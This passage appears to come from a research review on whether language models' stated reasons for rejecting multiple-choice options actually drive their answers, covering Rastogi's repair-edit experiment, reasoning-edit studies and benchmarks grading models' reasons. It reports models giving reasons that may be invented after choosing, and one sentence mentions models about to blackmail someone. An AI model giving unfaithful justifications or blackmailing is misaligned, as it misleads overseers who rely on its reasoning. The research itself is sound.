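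Other patterns would suggest that the stated reasons did not drive the answer. If adding a stinger made the spider, the beetle and the bee more likely by the same amount, the edit probably just made the fly less likely. If all three edits made only the bee more likely, the bee may simply be the model's second choice, which becomes more likely whenever something disrupts the first.

Side effects like the spider's arise because all four options share one description. In the film questions, each candidate has its own profile, so a tester can edit the rival's profile without changing the evidence for the chosen film. The location control also needs separate profiles, because with a single specimen description the tester can't add the stinger to a different option.

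### Editing the reasoning text instead

A tester could leave the question unchanged and edit the chain of thought, either deleting the sentence about the missing stinger or changing it to "it has a stinger, so it could be a bee". The model then continues from the edited text. This tests whether the written reason influences what follows, whereas a repair edit tests whether the model responds to the fact cited in that reason. As before, the drawback is that the question still contains the original information.

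Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, when they altered answer options partway through a model's reasoning. They tested six open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU. They inserted a step that misstated the options, placing it near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of the reasoning. One version moved every option to a different letter. The other changed a detail of the option the model was going to choose, so that it was no longer correct.

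Another language model judged whether the tested model had explicitly rejected the inserted step or followed it. Xiong and colleagues counted either response as faithful if the conclusion matched. A model that rejected the step had to keep its original conclusion, while one that followed it had to give the new letter in the first version and choose a different option in the second. Depending on the model, an average of 46% to 58% of responses to the science questions met this standard, as did 49% to 68% of responses to the factual questions. In one failure, the inserted step listed 19% under C, and QwQ-32B answered "B) 19%" without mentioning the change of letters.

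The wording of the inserted step had a large effect. QwQ's responses to the relettered science questions were faithful 40% of the time when the step began "Let me check the options again" and 69% of the time when it was worded as a correction. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to a step that interrupts and revises the earlier reasoning. But the second wording also described the correction as "reliable" and "external", so the models may have been responding to its apparent authority.

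In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues left the reasoning unchanged but added a wrong conclusion at the end. When they only stated a wrong answer to a science question, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 gave that answer 17% of the time. When they also argued for it, the model gave it 43% of the time. These rates rose to 40% and 63% when the model had to answer immediately instead of writing an explanation first, which suggests that it reconsiders the question while writing the explanation. Reconsidering may be sensible, and the researchers accept that ignoring a wrong conclusion can make answers more accurate.

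Neither experiment tests a reason for rejecting an option. When Xiong and colleagues made the chosen option wrong, they predicted that the model would abandon it, but not which option it would choose instead. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) came closer. It started the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, and in multiple-choice questions the argument had to support exactly one wrong option. Across 7,186 problems and 12 open models, about half of the responses were faithful by its definition. However, that definition required only that the reasoning be coherent and that its conclusion or the final answer change, not that either change to the option the argument supported.

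Anyone who edited a model's reason for rejecting an option would face four difficulties. The first is getting the edited reason into the model's own reasoning. Han and colleagues report that many commercial services check for tampering with a model's reasoning, and that models often treat reasoning pasted into the conversation as something the user said.

Deleting the reason may also have little effect on the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that when a single step is removed, the rest of the reasoning usually makes up for the loss. The model may also write the deleted reason again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by removing the content each time it returns and measuring the effect on the decision only in continuations where it stays out. A tester could do the same with every later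 mention of the missing stinger.

Handwritten replacements have a different weakness, since the model would probably not have written them. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the reasoning around them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the same model had generated at that point. They also had much less effect on the final decision. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend sampling from the model until it produces a sentence with the required meaning. This should work for matters of judgement, but a model that has just read "no stinger" may never write that there is one.

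Finally, the tester has to remove any stated answer from the reasoning. If the reasoning still ends "so the answer is D", the model may copy D regardless of the edited reason. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines this problem with 500 arithmetic solutions in which every step is correct but the closing statement gives a wrong answer.

### Changing the list of options

Third, the tester can change the list of options. If the tester removes "bee" and the model still answers "fly", the result is little evidence of whether the stinger mattered, because the specimen still lacks one and the model no longer has to reject the bee. Removing an option can test at most whether the model compares the remaining options as it did before.

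Removing an answer option often changes the relative probabilities a model gives to the remaining ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question on how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the model might give them 75% and 15%, even though the removed option had received almost no probability.

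Rajput and colleagues measured the same kind of instability by adding options. They gave Jev short texts to classify, first with only the correct label and the strongest wrong label as options, then with a third option added. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds between the first two by 0.20 to 0.23. A paraphrase of the wrong label shifted them by 0.43 to 0.52 on the two main datasets. In a small language model that saw all the options in its prompt, adding one option shifted the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. The paraphrase shifts are about as large as the content effect of 0.5 in the invented example, and the small model's shifts are larger, so a tester who edits the list while testing a reason could easily mistake one effect for the other. Repair edits avoid this problem because they leave the list unchanged.

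Replacing an option is more informative. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. If a model had sound reasons for rejecting the other three options, those reasons still apply, and it should reject all three again. On 13,346 English MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B's accuracy fell from 72% to 60% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40%. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same with 68 medical questions and asked the models to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29.

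Part of the fall may come from the wording of the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in multiple-choice tests but seldom correct, so models may have learned to avoid it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the altered questions, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, which suggests avoidance and not just ignorance. A model may also have rejected an option only because a better one was available. If it rejected the beetle because the fly fitted better, it can choose the beetle once the fly is gone without contradicting itself. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to compare each new answer with the model's original reason for rejecting that option, but both studies measured only accuracy.

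## Does supplying the fact a model called missing change its choice?

Rastogi's experiment appears to be the only one that supplies the fact a model called missing and then repeats the question. In small open models, the fact sometimes changed the choice where an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not. The effect was small and did not hold up in every set of questions. The irrelevant sentences produced the clearest result.

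### Building the questions

The questions come from 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several short passages. Four kinds of fact (dates of birth, dates of death, parentage and film directors) account for 98% of the usable questions. The experiment is therefore about missing biographical details, and its results may not hold for other kinds of reasons.

Usable reasons were hard to get. In the pilot, the models volunteered an elimination reason in 25 of 120 answers (20.8%) and gave one in 72.5% when asked. The profile refuted about 32% of the specific reasons, whether volunteered or requested, but the small number of volunteered reasons makes that comparison uncertain. Rastogi had set a minimum of 15 usable questions per model, and no model had more than 12 out of 40.

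In the main experiment, Rastogi always asked the model for its reason and then prepared five versions of each question. The table shows the five versions of the question on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected *The Hole in the Wall*. The question was whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later.

| Version | Added sentence | Edited profile | Llama's choice |
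|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R1 (repair edit) | The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall*, the rival | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| R2 (content control) | A season of Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall*, the rival | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R3 (location control) | The director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans*, which Llama did not mention | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
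| R4 (both controls) | A season of Chilean football | *The Subterraneans*, which Llama did not mention | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

A program ran eight integrity checks on these edits before they were given to any model. Besides the checks on profiles, options and dates described earlier, the word counts of the repair and the irrelevant sentence had to be within 20% of each other. Neither sentence could contain another candidate's full title, and the irrelevant one could not supply the missing fact. The last check required R3 and R4 to edit the same unmentioned option, and that option had to lack the missing fact. This check excluded more questions than any other and made the sample less representative. In one set, the models had answered 72.9% of the usable questions correctly, compared with 50.2% of all questions attempted.

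Rastogi ran the experiment three times. The first, small run suggested that the choice moved towards a third option almost as often as towards the repaired one, so the later design includes irrelevant sentences. The second run had 295 usable questions, but one model, Qwen, accounted for 77.8% of the net effect and only 32% of the questions. Without Qwen, the effect was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.54).

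The main results come from the third run, which has three parts. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered four-option questions, and 387 of the 1,204 were usable. In the second, the same models answered six-option questions, and 563 of the 1,293 were usable. In the third, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 answered four-option questions, and 314 of the 875 were usable.

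### The main result

The main result comes from the original three models on the four-option questions. For each question, Rastogi recorded whether the model switched to the rival after the repair edit and whether it switched after the irrelevant sentence. On 25 questions it switched only after the repair edit, and on 7 only after the irrelevant sentence. On the other roughly 350 questions, it switched after both edits or after neither.

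The exact McNemar test estimates how easily chance could produce such a split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain that it uses only the pairs with different outcomes, here 25 + 7 = 32. If the missing fact had no more effect than the irrelevant sentence, each of the 32 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

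$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{32}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.0021$$

The matched-pairs odds ratio measures the size of the effect, and it is just one count divided by the other, 25/7 = 3.57. Its 95% confidence interval follows from a standard formula that Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, also use:

$$\ln\frac{25}{7} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{7}}$$

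Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 1.54 to 8.26. The data are therefore compatible with a weak effect or a strong one.

Rastogi made twelve such comparisons. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. The Holm correction compensates for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on until a product is no longer below 0.05 (Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy, 2021, *MultipleTesting.com*). The main result has the third-smallest p-value of the twelve, so it is multiplied by 10, which gives a corrected value of 0.021.

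The odds ratio of 3.57 leaves out the 350 or so questions on which the choice of sentence made no difference. Across all of the questions, about 380, the net gain is only 25 − 7 = 18 switches, or under 5%. This percentage is not the share of stated reasons that were faithful, because a count of switches misses smaller gains. The average gain in probability was also small. When the models had to answer with a single letter, the rival's probability was 3.8 percentage points higher after the repair edit than after the irrelevant sentence.

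The result did not depend on any one model. The uncorrected p-value is 0.012 without Llama, 0.007 without Mistral and 0.035 without Qwen.

### The comparisons that failed

The table shows all twelve comparisons. In each cell, the first number is how many questions had only the first edit move the choice to the option it edited, and the second is how many had only the second edit do so. The corrected p-value is in brackets.

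| First edit against second edit | Original models, four options | Other models, four options | Original models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at the rival | 25–7 (0.021) | 10–6 (1.000) | 32–15 (0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned option | 17–6 (0.243) | 13–4 (0.245) | 22–5 (0.017) |
| Missing fact at the rival against the same sentence at the unmentioned option | 34–18 (0.243) | 15–18 (1.000) | 51–25 (0.035) |
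| Irrelevant sentence at the rival against the same sentence at the unmentioned option | 19–9 (0.349) | 11–9 (1.000) | 36–9 (0.0008) |

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect whether the missing fact would help an option the model had not mentioned. With the original models and four options, the split was 17 to 6, which was not significant after correction. With six options it was 22 to 5, which was significant, but without Mistral even the uncorrected p-value rises to 0.30. The missing fact therefore had a significant effect on the rival with four options and on the unmentioned option with six, but never on both in the same set of questions.

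These failures may be partly due to the exact McNemar test, which Fagerland and colleagues found so conservative that they advise against using it. They recommend a version called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the 17 to 6 split, this lowers the p-value from 0.035 to about 0.023. After the Holm correction it is still about 0.16, and the same four comparisons pass under either version.

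Neither content comparison passed with the second set of models. Each had only 16 or 17 informative questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Rastogi compared the two sets of models directly and could not rule out that the effects were the same. The second set was also a poor test of whether the result generalises, because all three of its models are Qwen models or derived from one.

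A smaller check used two unrelated models, Phi-3.5-mini and Granite-3.0-8B, on 186 questions. The missing fact raised the edited option's probability more than the irrelevant sentence did, by 5.2 percentage points when the rival was edited and 10.9 points when the unmentioned option was edited. For the rival, the missing fact also changed the written choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The missing fact changed the written choice significantly more often for the unmentioned option than for the rival.

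All six content comparisons in the table's first two rows lean towards the missing fact. They are not independent, because the two comparisons in each column use the same questions and two columns use the same models. Still, we would expect this consistency from a small real effect that a study of this size can detect only some of the time.

### Did it matter which option received the fact?

If a model rejected a film because its profile omitted the director's death, we might expect adding that fact to help that film in particular. The six-option questions seem to support this. On 51 of them, the missing fact changed the choice only when it was added to the rival's profile, and on 25 only when it was added to the unmentioned option's. But the difference is no longer significant after correction if we exclude cases where the model ranked the rival below its choice without calling anything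 missing.

The irrelevant sentence produced the same pattern. On 36 questions it moved the choice only when placed at the rival, and on 9 only when placed at the unmentioned option (corrected p = 0.0008). This is the strongest of the twelve results, and it holds when any one model is left out. The sentence was about Chilean football and couldn't supply the missing fact, so the choice must be easier to move at the rival for some other reason.

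A fairer comparison uses the counts from all four edits. With the original models and four options, the missing fact's net advantage over the irrelevant sentence is 18 questions when added to the rival (25 − 7) and 11 when added to the unmentioned option (17 − 6). With the other models it is 4 and 9, and with six options it is 17 and 17. The totals are 39 questions for the rival and 37 for the unmentioned option, out of about 1,240. Supplying the fact therefore helped the unmentioned option almost as much as the option a model had rejected for lacking it.

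This does not refute the stated reasons, because a gain at both places could come from a general rule against profiles that lack the fact or from a preference for profiles with more relevant-sounding detail, and the experiment can't tell which. Rastogi points out that it would help to include an unmentioned option whose profile already states the fact, but one of the integrity checks currently forbids this. Replacing that check and running the new version would take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

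Rastogi gives two possible explanations for why irrelevant text has more effect on the rival. The rival may be the alternative the model is actually considering, so any disturbance affects it first, or it may just start closer to being chosen. On the six-option questions, the rival's average probability before any edit was 0.140, against 0.060 for the unmentioned option, so a smaller increase would be enough to make it the model's choice.

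To test the second account, Rastogi looked at questions where the two options' starting probabilities were within a factor of three of each other. On the 87 six-option questions that qualified, the irrelevant sentence still changed the choice more often when applied to the rival, by 8 to 1. That is some evidence against the second account, but 85 of the 87 questions came from Llama, and a proper test would need roughly 728 informative questions instead of nine. With a limit of 1.5 instead of three, the split was 4 to 0, which is too few questions for a significant result.

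None of this undermines the comparison of 25 with 7, because both of those edits went into the rival's profile.

### The written choice and the letter probability disagree

After each edit, Rastogi also made the model answer with a single token and recorded the probability of each option's letter. Differences in these probabilities were in the same direction as those in the written choices for the six comparisons between the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence. They were in the opposite direction for four of the six comparisons between the rival and the unmentioned option.

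Written choices and letter probabilities disagreed most sharply on the strongest result. With six options, the irrelevant sentence moved written choices to the rival far more often than to the unmentioned option. Letter probabilities alone would have shown the opposite effect. On average, the sentence changed the rival's probability by 2.6 percentage points less than the unmentioned option's (confidence interval for the difference −4.6 to −0.7 points).

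Rastogi tested three possible explanations for the gap, and none accounted for it. Adjusting for the rival's higher starting point, which leaves it less room to gain, widened the gap from −0.026 to −0.082. An option's lead over its closest competitor, which determines the written choice, moved in the same direction as its probability. The gap also did not come from a few large drops outweighing many small gains, since the difference went against the rival on 226 questions and in its favour on 181.

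Part of the answer may be that the two readouts depend on different models. With six options, the written result for the missing fact at the unmentioned option depends on Mistral, while the matching probability result depends on Llama. The probability version of the main result also depends on Llama, but the written version doesn't depend on any one model. So even where the readouts agree, they support each other less than they seem to.

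*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two weaknesses of the single-token method. A model may begin with words other than a letter, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that is not its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". In Rastogi's experiment, the model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs always began with a marker that opens its reasoning, so the method failed on all 425 attempts. Another model gave a complete set of letter probabilities in only 55.4% of cases with four options and 32.8% with six.

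The wording and layout of the prompt also mattered. Rastogi first put the instruction to answer with one letter in a separate message, then moved it to the end of the existing message. In the one model that allowed the comparison, this move changed the edited option's probability by a factor of about ten or more in 178 to 207 of 504 cases. All the reported figures come from the corrected prompt. The written choice is the more natural measure for this question because it is what a user sees, but the disagreement is still a reason to distrust any conclusion here that depends on where the edit went.

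### What else the missing fact changed

In the example, the question was which film's director died later, and the added sentence gave *The Hole in the Wall* a director who died in 2010. *The Hole* was not among the six options, so Llama may have mistaken *The Hole in the Wall* for it. If so, the late date of death was direct evidence for choosing that film. Llama could have switched sensibly in response to the new fact, in which case we would learn little about why it had rejected the film before.

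Rastogi checked whether the dates themselves could explain the results. Of the 1,264 usable questions, 594 asked about an order in time and had a date as the repair. If the dates were producing the effect, it should be smaller on the other questions. For the main result it was larger, with an odds ratio of 5.33 on the other questions and 2.25 on the date questions.

A second check was meant to determine whether each added date made the repaired option correct, but few questions allowed this. Only 4 of the 59 switches to the rival on these date questions could be scored, and in one of those the new date had made the rival the right answer. The problem remains open for the 405 of the 594 date questions that ask about a film's director, as in the example.

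Another difference is that repairs came from the other profiles in the same question, while all but one of the 1,264 irrelevant sentences came from elsewhere in the dataset. As a result, 28.0% of the repairs mentioned another candidate, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant sentences. A repair might therefore have drawn attention by linking the rival to a competitor. But when Rastogi kept only the questions on which neither sentence mentioned a competitor, the main effect was stronger, with an odds ratio of 4.75, compared with 3.14 on the questions available for this check.

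The irrelevant sentences also stated a family relationship more often than the repairs did (20% to 30% versus 3% to 4%). Matching the two sets on this lowered the main odds ratio to 2.33, which was no longer significant (p = 0.12), but increased both six-option effects.

Fluency is the more serious difference. The two sentences differed in predictability to the models by an average of about 1.1 nats per token, or a factor of three in the probability of each token. The football sentence, which began "The The Hole in the Wall", suggests that the irrelevant sentences were the odder ones. A fluent sentence might affect a model's choice more than a garbled one, whether or not it supplies the fact the model called missing. On the one-third of questions where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the main odds ratio fell to 2.00 and the uncorrected p-value rose to 0.099. This weaker result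 reflects a smaller estimated effect as well as a smaller sample.

Rastogi chose all these subsets after seeing the data and did not correct for multiple tests. Given these differences, Rastogi says the comparisons put bounds on an effect but do not establish one. A better experiment would match the two sentences for fluency in advance.

### Misreading the model's answer

Programs that extract a model's choice from its text often fail. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often simple text patterns failed to find an answer on multiple-choice tests. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the failure rate ranged from 5.2% on easy science questions to 47.4% on the difficult exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Testers can spot a missing answer more easily than a wrongly extracted one.

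In Rastogi's experiment, the first version of the program returned an option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that allowed a check. After the irrelevant sentence about football, for example, Llama answered "E) Nootrukku Nooru" and then explained why it had ruled out A, but the program recorded A. Tests of elimination reasons are especially vulnerable to this error because models often name the rejected option right after their answer, and the tester is counting how much more often that same option is chosen.

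With the faulty program, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four. Rastogi fixed the program, compared the new version with an independent rule on 10,038 responses, and found no disagreements. Two smaller faults also needed fixing: the program had recognised only the letters A to D, although some questions had six options, and it had sometimes failed to recognise a title when the model left out the part in brackets.

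Five other defects remain in the data because fixing them would require new responses from the models. One is that some rejections only rank the rival lower. Another is that the length check could never fail, because the program chose irrelevant sentences by the same measure the check used. The check for other candidates' titles also missed partial mentions, which is why so many repairs named a competitor.

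The last two defects are text-matching errors. The program found "son" inside "person" and "Johnson", so it mislabelled 112 of 127 questions as about parentage. It also found "died" inside "studied", so it accepted a few sentences about education as giving dates of death. This error affected only 6 of 648 date repairs, and removing those repairs changed no count by more than one. Rastogi has released every raw response, so others can look for further errors.

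Asking the model again always produces a second decision. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Rastogi adds that we also don't know whether the effect found here is the kind that could show this, because no one has yet separated the effect of the missing fact from the other differences between the sentences.

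## Do models reject wrong options for sound reasons?

Rastogi's experiment tested whether a reason affected the choice. Other researchers have asked whether models' reasons against wrong options are sound. Some give a model human-written reasons and check whether it can match each reason to its option. Others grade reasons that the model writes itself. Their results show that a model can pick the right answer and still be wrong about why the other options fail.

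### Recognising why an option is wrong

*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) introduces RULE, a dataset built from reading questions in graduate admission exams. In one question, Trisha says families have become worse at raising children and should return to traditional values. Jerod replies that families may be less stable than they were, but most people don't mind. The task is to identify what the two disagree about. The correct option is whether the family is "adequate as it is", and one wrong option is whether it is "no longer traditional".

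RULE adds subquestions about the individual options. For "no longer traditional", the subquestion is, in effect, why Trisha and Jerod don't disagree about this. The right answer is that both think families are no longer traditional. The wrong answers include reasons for accepting or rejecting other options, so the model has to find the reason that applies to this option.

To make the subquestions, Kawabata and Sugawara paid people to write a one-sentence reason for each of the four options in 1,200 questions. A different person then tried to match each reason to its option, and the researchers discarded the roughly 20% of reasons that failed this check. InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the text of the subquestions, and the four reasons became the answer choices, with "None of the above choices" replacing a discarded reason. Three more people tried each subquestion, and the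 researchers kept those that people could answer reliably. This left 943 main questions and 3,003 subquestions, of which 785 were about the correct option and 2,218 about a wrong one.

The table gives the best score on each kind of question among models that had not seen example subquestions.

| Kind of question | Best model | Best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3% | 91.5% |
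| All subquestions | Flan-UL2 | 65.7% | 82.6% |
| Subquestions about the correct option | LLaMA 2 70B | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Subquestions about wrong options | Flan-UL2 | 59.1% | 78.9% |

The best model was 3 points behind people at explaining why the correct option was correct, but almost 20 points behind at explaining why the others were wrong. Models that did well on the main questions also didn't always do well on the subquestions about wrong options. LLaMA 2 70B did best on the main questions but scored only 49.4% on those subquestions, and only 50.5% when it had answered the main question correctly. Flan-UL2 did best on the subquestions about wrong options but answered only 56.2% of the main questions correctly.

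Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that the models could choose the correct answer without fully understanding why the other options were wrong. But subquestions about wrong options usually contain a negation, which might have made them harder for the models. To check this, the researchers left out the subquestions and had InstructGPT match each option directly to one of the four reasons. It matched 89.7% of the correct options and 31.5% of the wrong ones, where guessing would give 25%. They take this as evidence that the models' difficulty is with the reasons themselves. But InstructGPT had scored 57.1% on wrong options when it did see the subquestions, so the negations can't have been its main problem, and the matching task may have been difficult in some other way.

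A right answer to a subquestion is also weak evidence that the model understood the passage. When the researchers removed the passage, InstructGPT's accuracy fell by 23 points on the main questions but by only about 4 on the subquestions. When the prompt included example subquestions, accuracy on the subquestions didn't fall at all. A model can apparently answer many of them by matching words. In the example above, the phrase "no longer traditional" appears in both the subquestion and the correct reason.

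These models are from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of six models, most of them newer: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. Their benchmark, ESTBOOK, has 10,576 questions from the SAT, GRE, GMAT, TOEFL and IELTS. In the part about wrong options, the model sees a wrong option with a rationale and has to accept or reject it.

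Tang and colleagues sorted the wrong options by the kind of mistake that would lead someone to choose them. Some options contradict the passage, and some go beyond it. Others quote the passage accurately but don't answer the question, or give a number that a student would reach by stopping halfway through a calculation. They report that GPT-5 and Claude were notably worse at judging these options than at solving questions, and that doing well at one did not guarantee doing well at the other. The models usually identified what a question was asking, but went wrong when they had to connect it to the relevant text or turn it into an equation.

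Tang and colleagues think the models' own reasoning leads them to accept options that sound plausible. That may be right, but the fact that a model accepted an option doesn't show why it did. The test also has only wrong options, so a model that rejected everything would never make the error that the test penalises. A version with some correct options would be more informative.

### The reasons models write themselves

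When InstructGPT wrote its own reasons for 50 of the RULE options, instead of choosing among reasons people had written, Kawabata and Sugawara preferred the human-written reason in 35 cases. They judged whether each reason was needed to settle the option (necessity) and whether it applied to that option alone (specificity).

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* graded models' own reasons on a larger scale, using the exam that determines which specialties new doctors in Spain can train in. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. Before giving its final answer, each model had to state whether each option was the one to mark and give a one-sentence clinical reason.

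Physicians had already published comments on many of these questions, sometimes discussing the wrong options one by one. The researchers used 108 questions with comments on at least two options, leaving out those where the physician disagreed with the official answer. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged each reason against the physician's comment and labelled it the same, different but valid, or wrong. Reasons that were irrelevant, unsupported or too vague also counted as wrong.

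The last column of the table shows how often a model that answered correctly rejected at least one wrong option for a reason the judge labelled wrong. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Accuracy when giving only a number | Accuracy when giving reasons | Correct answers with graded rejections | Share with an unsound rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 56% | 60 | 38% (27–51%) |
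| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 73% | 79 | 19% (12–29%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 67% | 72 | 15% (9–25%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77% | 62% | 67 | 13% (7–24%) |

Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than the two largest models. Medical training made no detectable difference, since MedGemma and Gemma had similar rates.

One question described a former smoker with chronic lung disease who had newly developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer as the most plausible cause. But it rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, on the grounds that fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing". Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The physician ruled out the other conditions because they don't cause clubbing so suddenly.

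The judge also made mistakes. One option claimed that a patient with severe diabetic kidney disease was unlikely to be losing more than 500 mg of protein a day in urine. Gemma rejected this because such a loss is likely, which was also the physician's reason, but the judge labelled Gemma's reason wrong. It did the same to two other models. Mistakes like this inflate the rates in the table. Gemma's 13% represents only nine answers, so one mistake could move it by more than a percentage point.

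The judge may also have erred in the other direction, by accepting unsound reasons. It labelled 64% to 74% of the reasons for rejecting wrong options as different from the physician's but valid. The physician's comment was less help in those cases, so the judge had to rely more on its own medical knowledge. No physician has checked its labels, so we don't know which kind of mistake was more common.

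The models' confidence didn't indicate which answers had unsound rejections. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option when it had to reply with only a number. Depending on the model, average confidence was between 0.4 points lower and 2.0 points higher for correct answers with an unsound rejection than for other correct answers. The only statistically clear difference was for Qwen3-14B, which was slightly more confident when a rejection was unsound. The confidence that models stated alongside their reasons didn't indicate which answers had unsound rejections either.

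The models' high overall confidence makes this result less surprising. Over the full set of 1,552 exam questions, their average confidence was between 91% and 99%, although they answered only 62% to 76% correctly. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for a difference to appear. The confidence scores also came from a run in which the models wrote no reasons. The text of an unsound reason therefore could not have affected them, though a false belief behind the reason could have.

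### How asking for reasons changes the answers

All four models were less accurate when they had to give reasons. Three lost 4 to 5 percentage points, and Gemma lost 15, so at least 16 of Gemma's 108 answers changed between the two runs. For those questions, its reasons can't explain the answer it gave when it replied with only a number, because that answer was different.

The request for reasons may not be the only cause, since the researchers also changed how they read the answer. They took the option number with the highest probability when they didn't ask for reasons, and the answer the model wrote at the end when they did. Rastogi's results showed that these two methods can give different answers to the same question.

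Rastogi found almost no change in accuracy after asking models which candidate they had ruled out. The order of the steps may explain the difference. In Rastogi's film example, the model named its choice before giving its reason, so the reason could no longer affect the choice. On the medical exam, the models had to write a verdict and a reason for every option before their final answer, so an early mistake could carry over into that answer, and a sound reason could improve it.

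Other prompts can improve accuracy. Tang and colleagues told models to copy out the relevant words of a passage before interpreting it. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on GRE reading questions from 69.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 84.1%, and GPT-5's from 87.1% to 90.4%. Copying gives the model accurate text to work from, whereas a one-sentence clinical reason may introduce a false claim.

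### Four combinations of soundness and faithfulness

None of these studies tested whether the reasons drove the answers. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes that exams for models should require explanations, and that graders should score them separately for factuality, plausibility and faithfulness. A grader could then catch a right answer with a bad justification, or give partial credit to a good argument for a wrong answer.

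But Balepur and colleagues use "faithfulness" in two ways. When they describe the scoring, they call an explanation faithful if it supports the chosen answer, which is coherence. When they discuss models' weaknesses, they call an explanation unfaithful if it doesn't reflect the model's true reasoning. They cite RULE in that second discussion, although RULE only tests whether models can recognise sound reasons.

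The clubbing question shows why it helps to distinguish soundness from faithfulness. MedGemma's reason for rejecting fibrosis was unsound, but we don't know whether it was faithful. In the table, four invented models choose lung cancer and explain why they rejected fibrosis.

| Combination | Stated reason | What actually led the model to reject fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and faithful | Fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing so suddenly | The sudden onset |
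| Sound but unfaithful | Fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing so suddenly | The model links smoking with lung cancer and ignores the onset |
| Unsound but faithful | Fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing | The model's false belief that it doesn't |
| Unsound and unfaithful | Fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing | The model links smoking with lung cancer and makes up the reason when asked |

A grader with the physician's comment would pass both models that mention the sudden onset and fail both that deny the link between fibrosis and clubbing. To find out which models were faithful, a tester would have to change the question. If a model says the onset was too sudden, the tester can rewrite the case so that the clubbing developed over many years. If it says fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing, the tester can add a sentence stating that it does. If the stated reason mattered, either edit should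 shift the model toward fibrosis more than an irrelevant edit does. But a model that originally relied on something else, here the patient's smoking, might respond to the new detail anyway, as in Rastogi's film example.

When a model rejects a wrong option for a false reason, the mistake helps it answer correctly. Someone who believes that fibrosis never causes clubbing, for example, will correctly rule it out here. The same belief would lead to a wrong answer only on a question where fibrosis was the answer. The medical study counted unsound rejections only among correct answers, where an accuracy score would not reveal them.

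A sound reason isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. The 108 questions came from exams held years before the models' release, and physicians had published explanations for them. A model trained on those explanations could repeat one regardless of what led it to its answer. Even a model that hadn't seen them can usually find something true to say against a wrong diagnosis if it knows a lot of medicine. The share of unsound rejections is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful ones, since all of Gemma's unsound reasons could have been faithful and many of its sound ones could have been added after it chose its answer.

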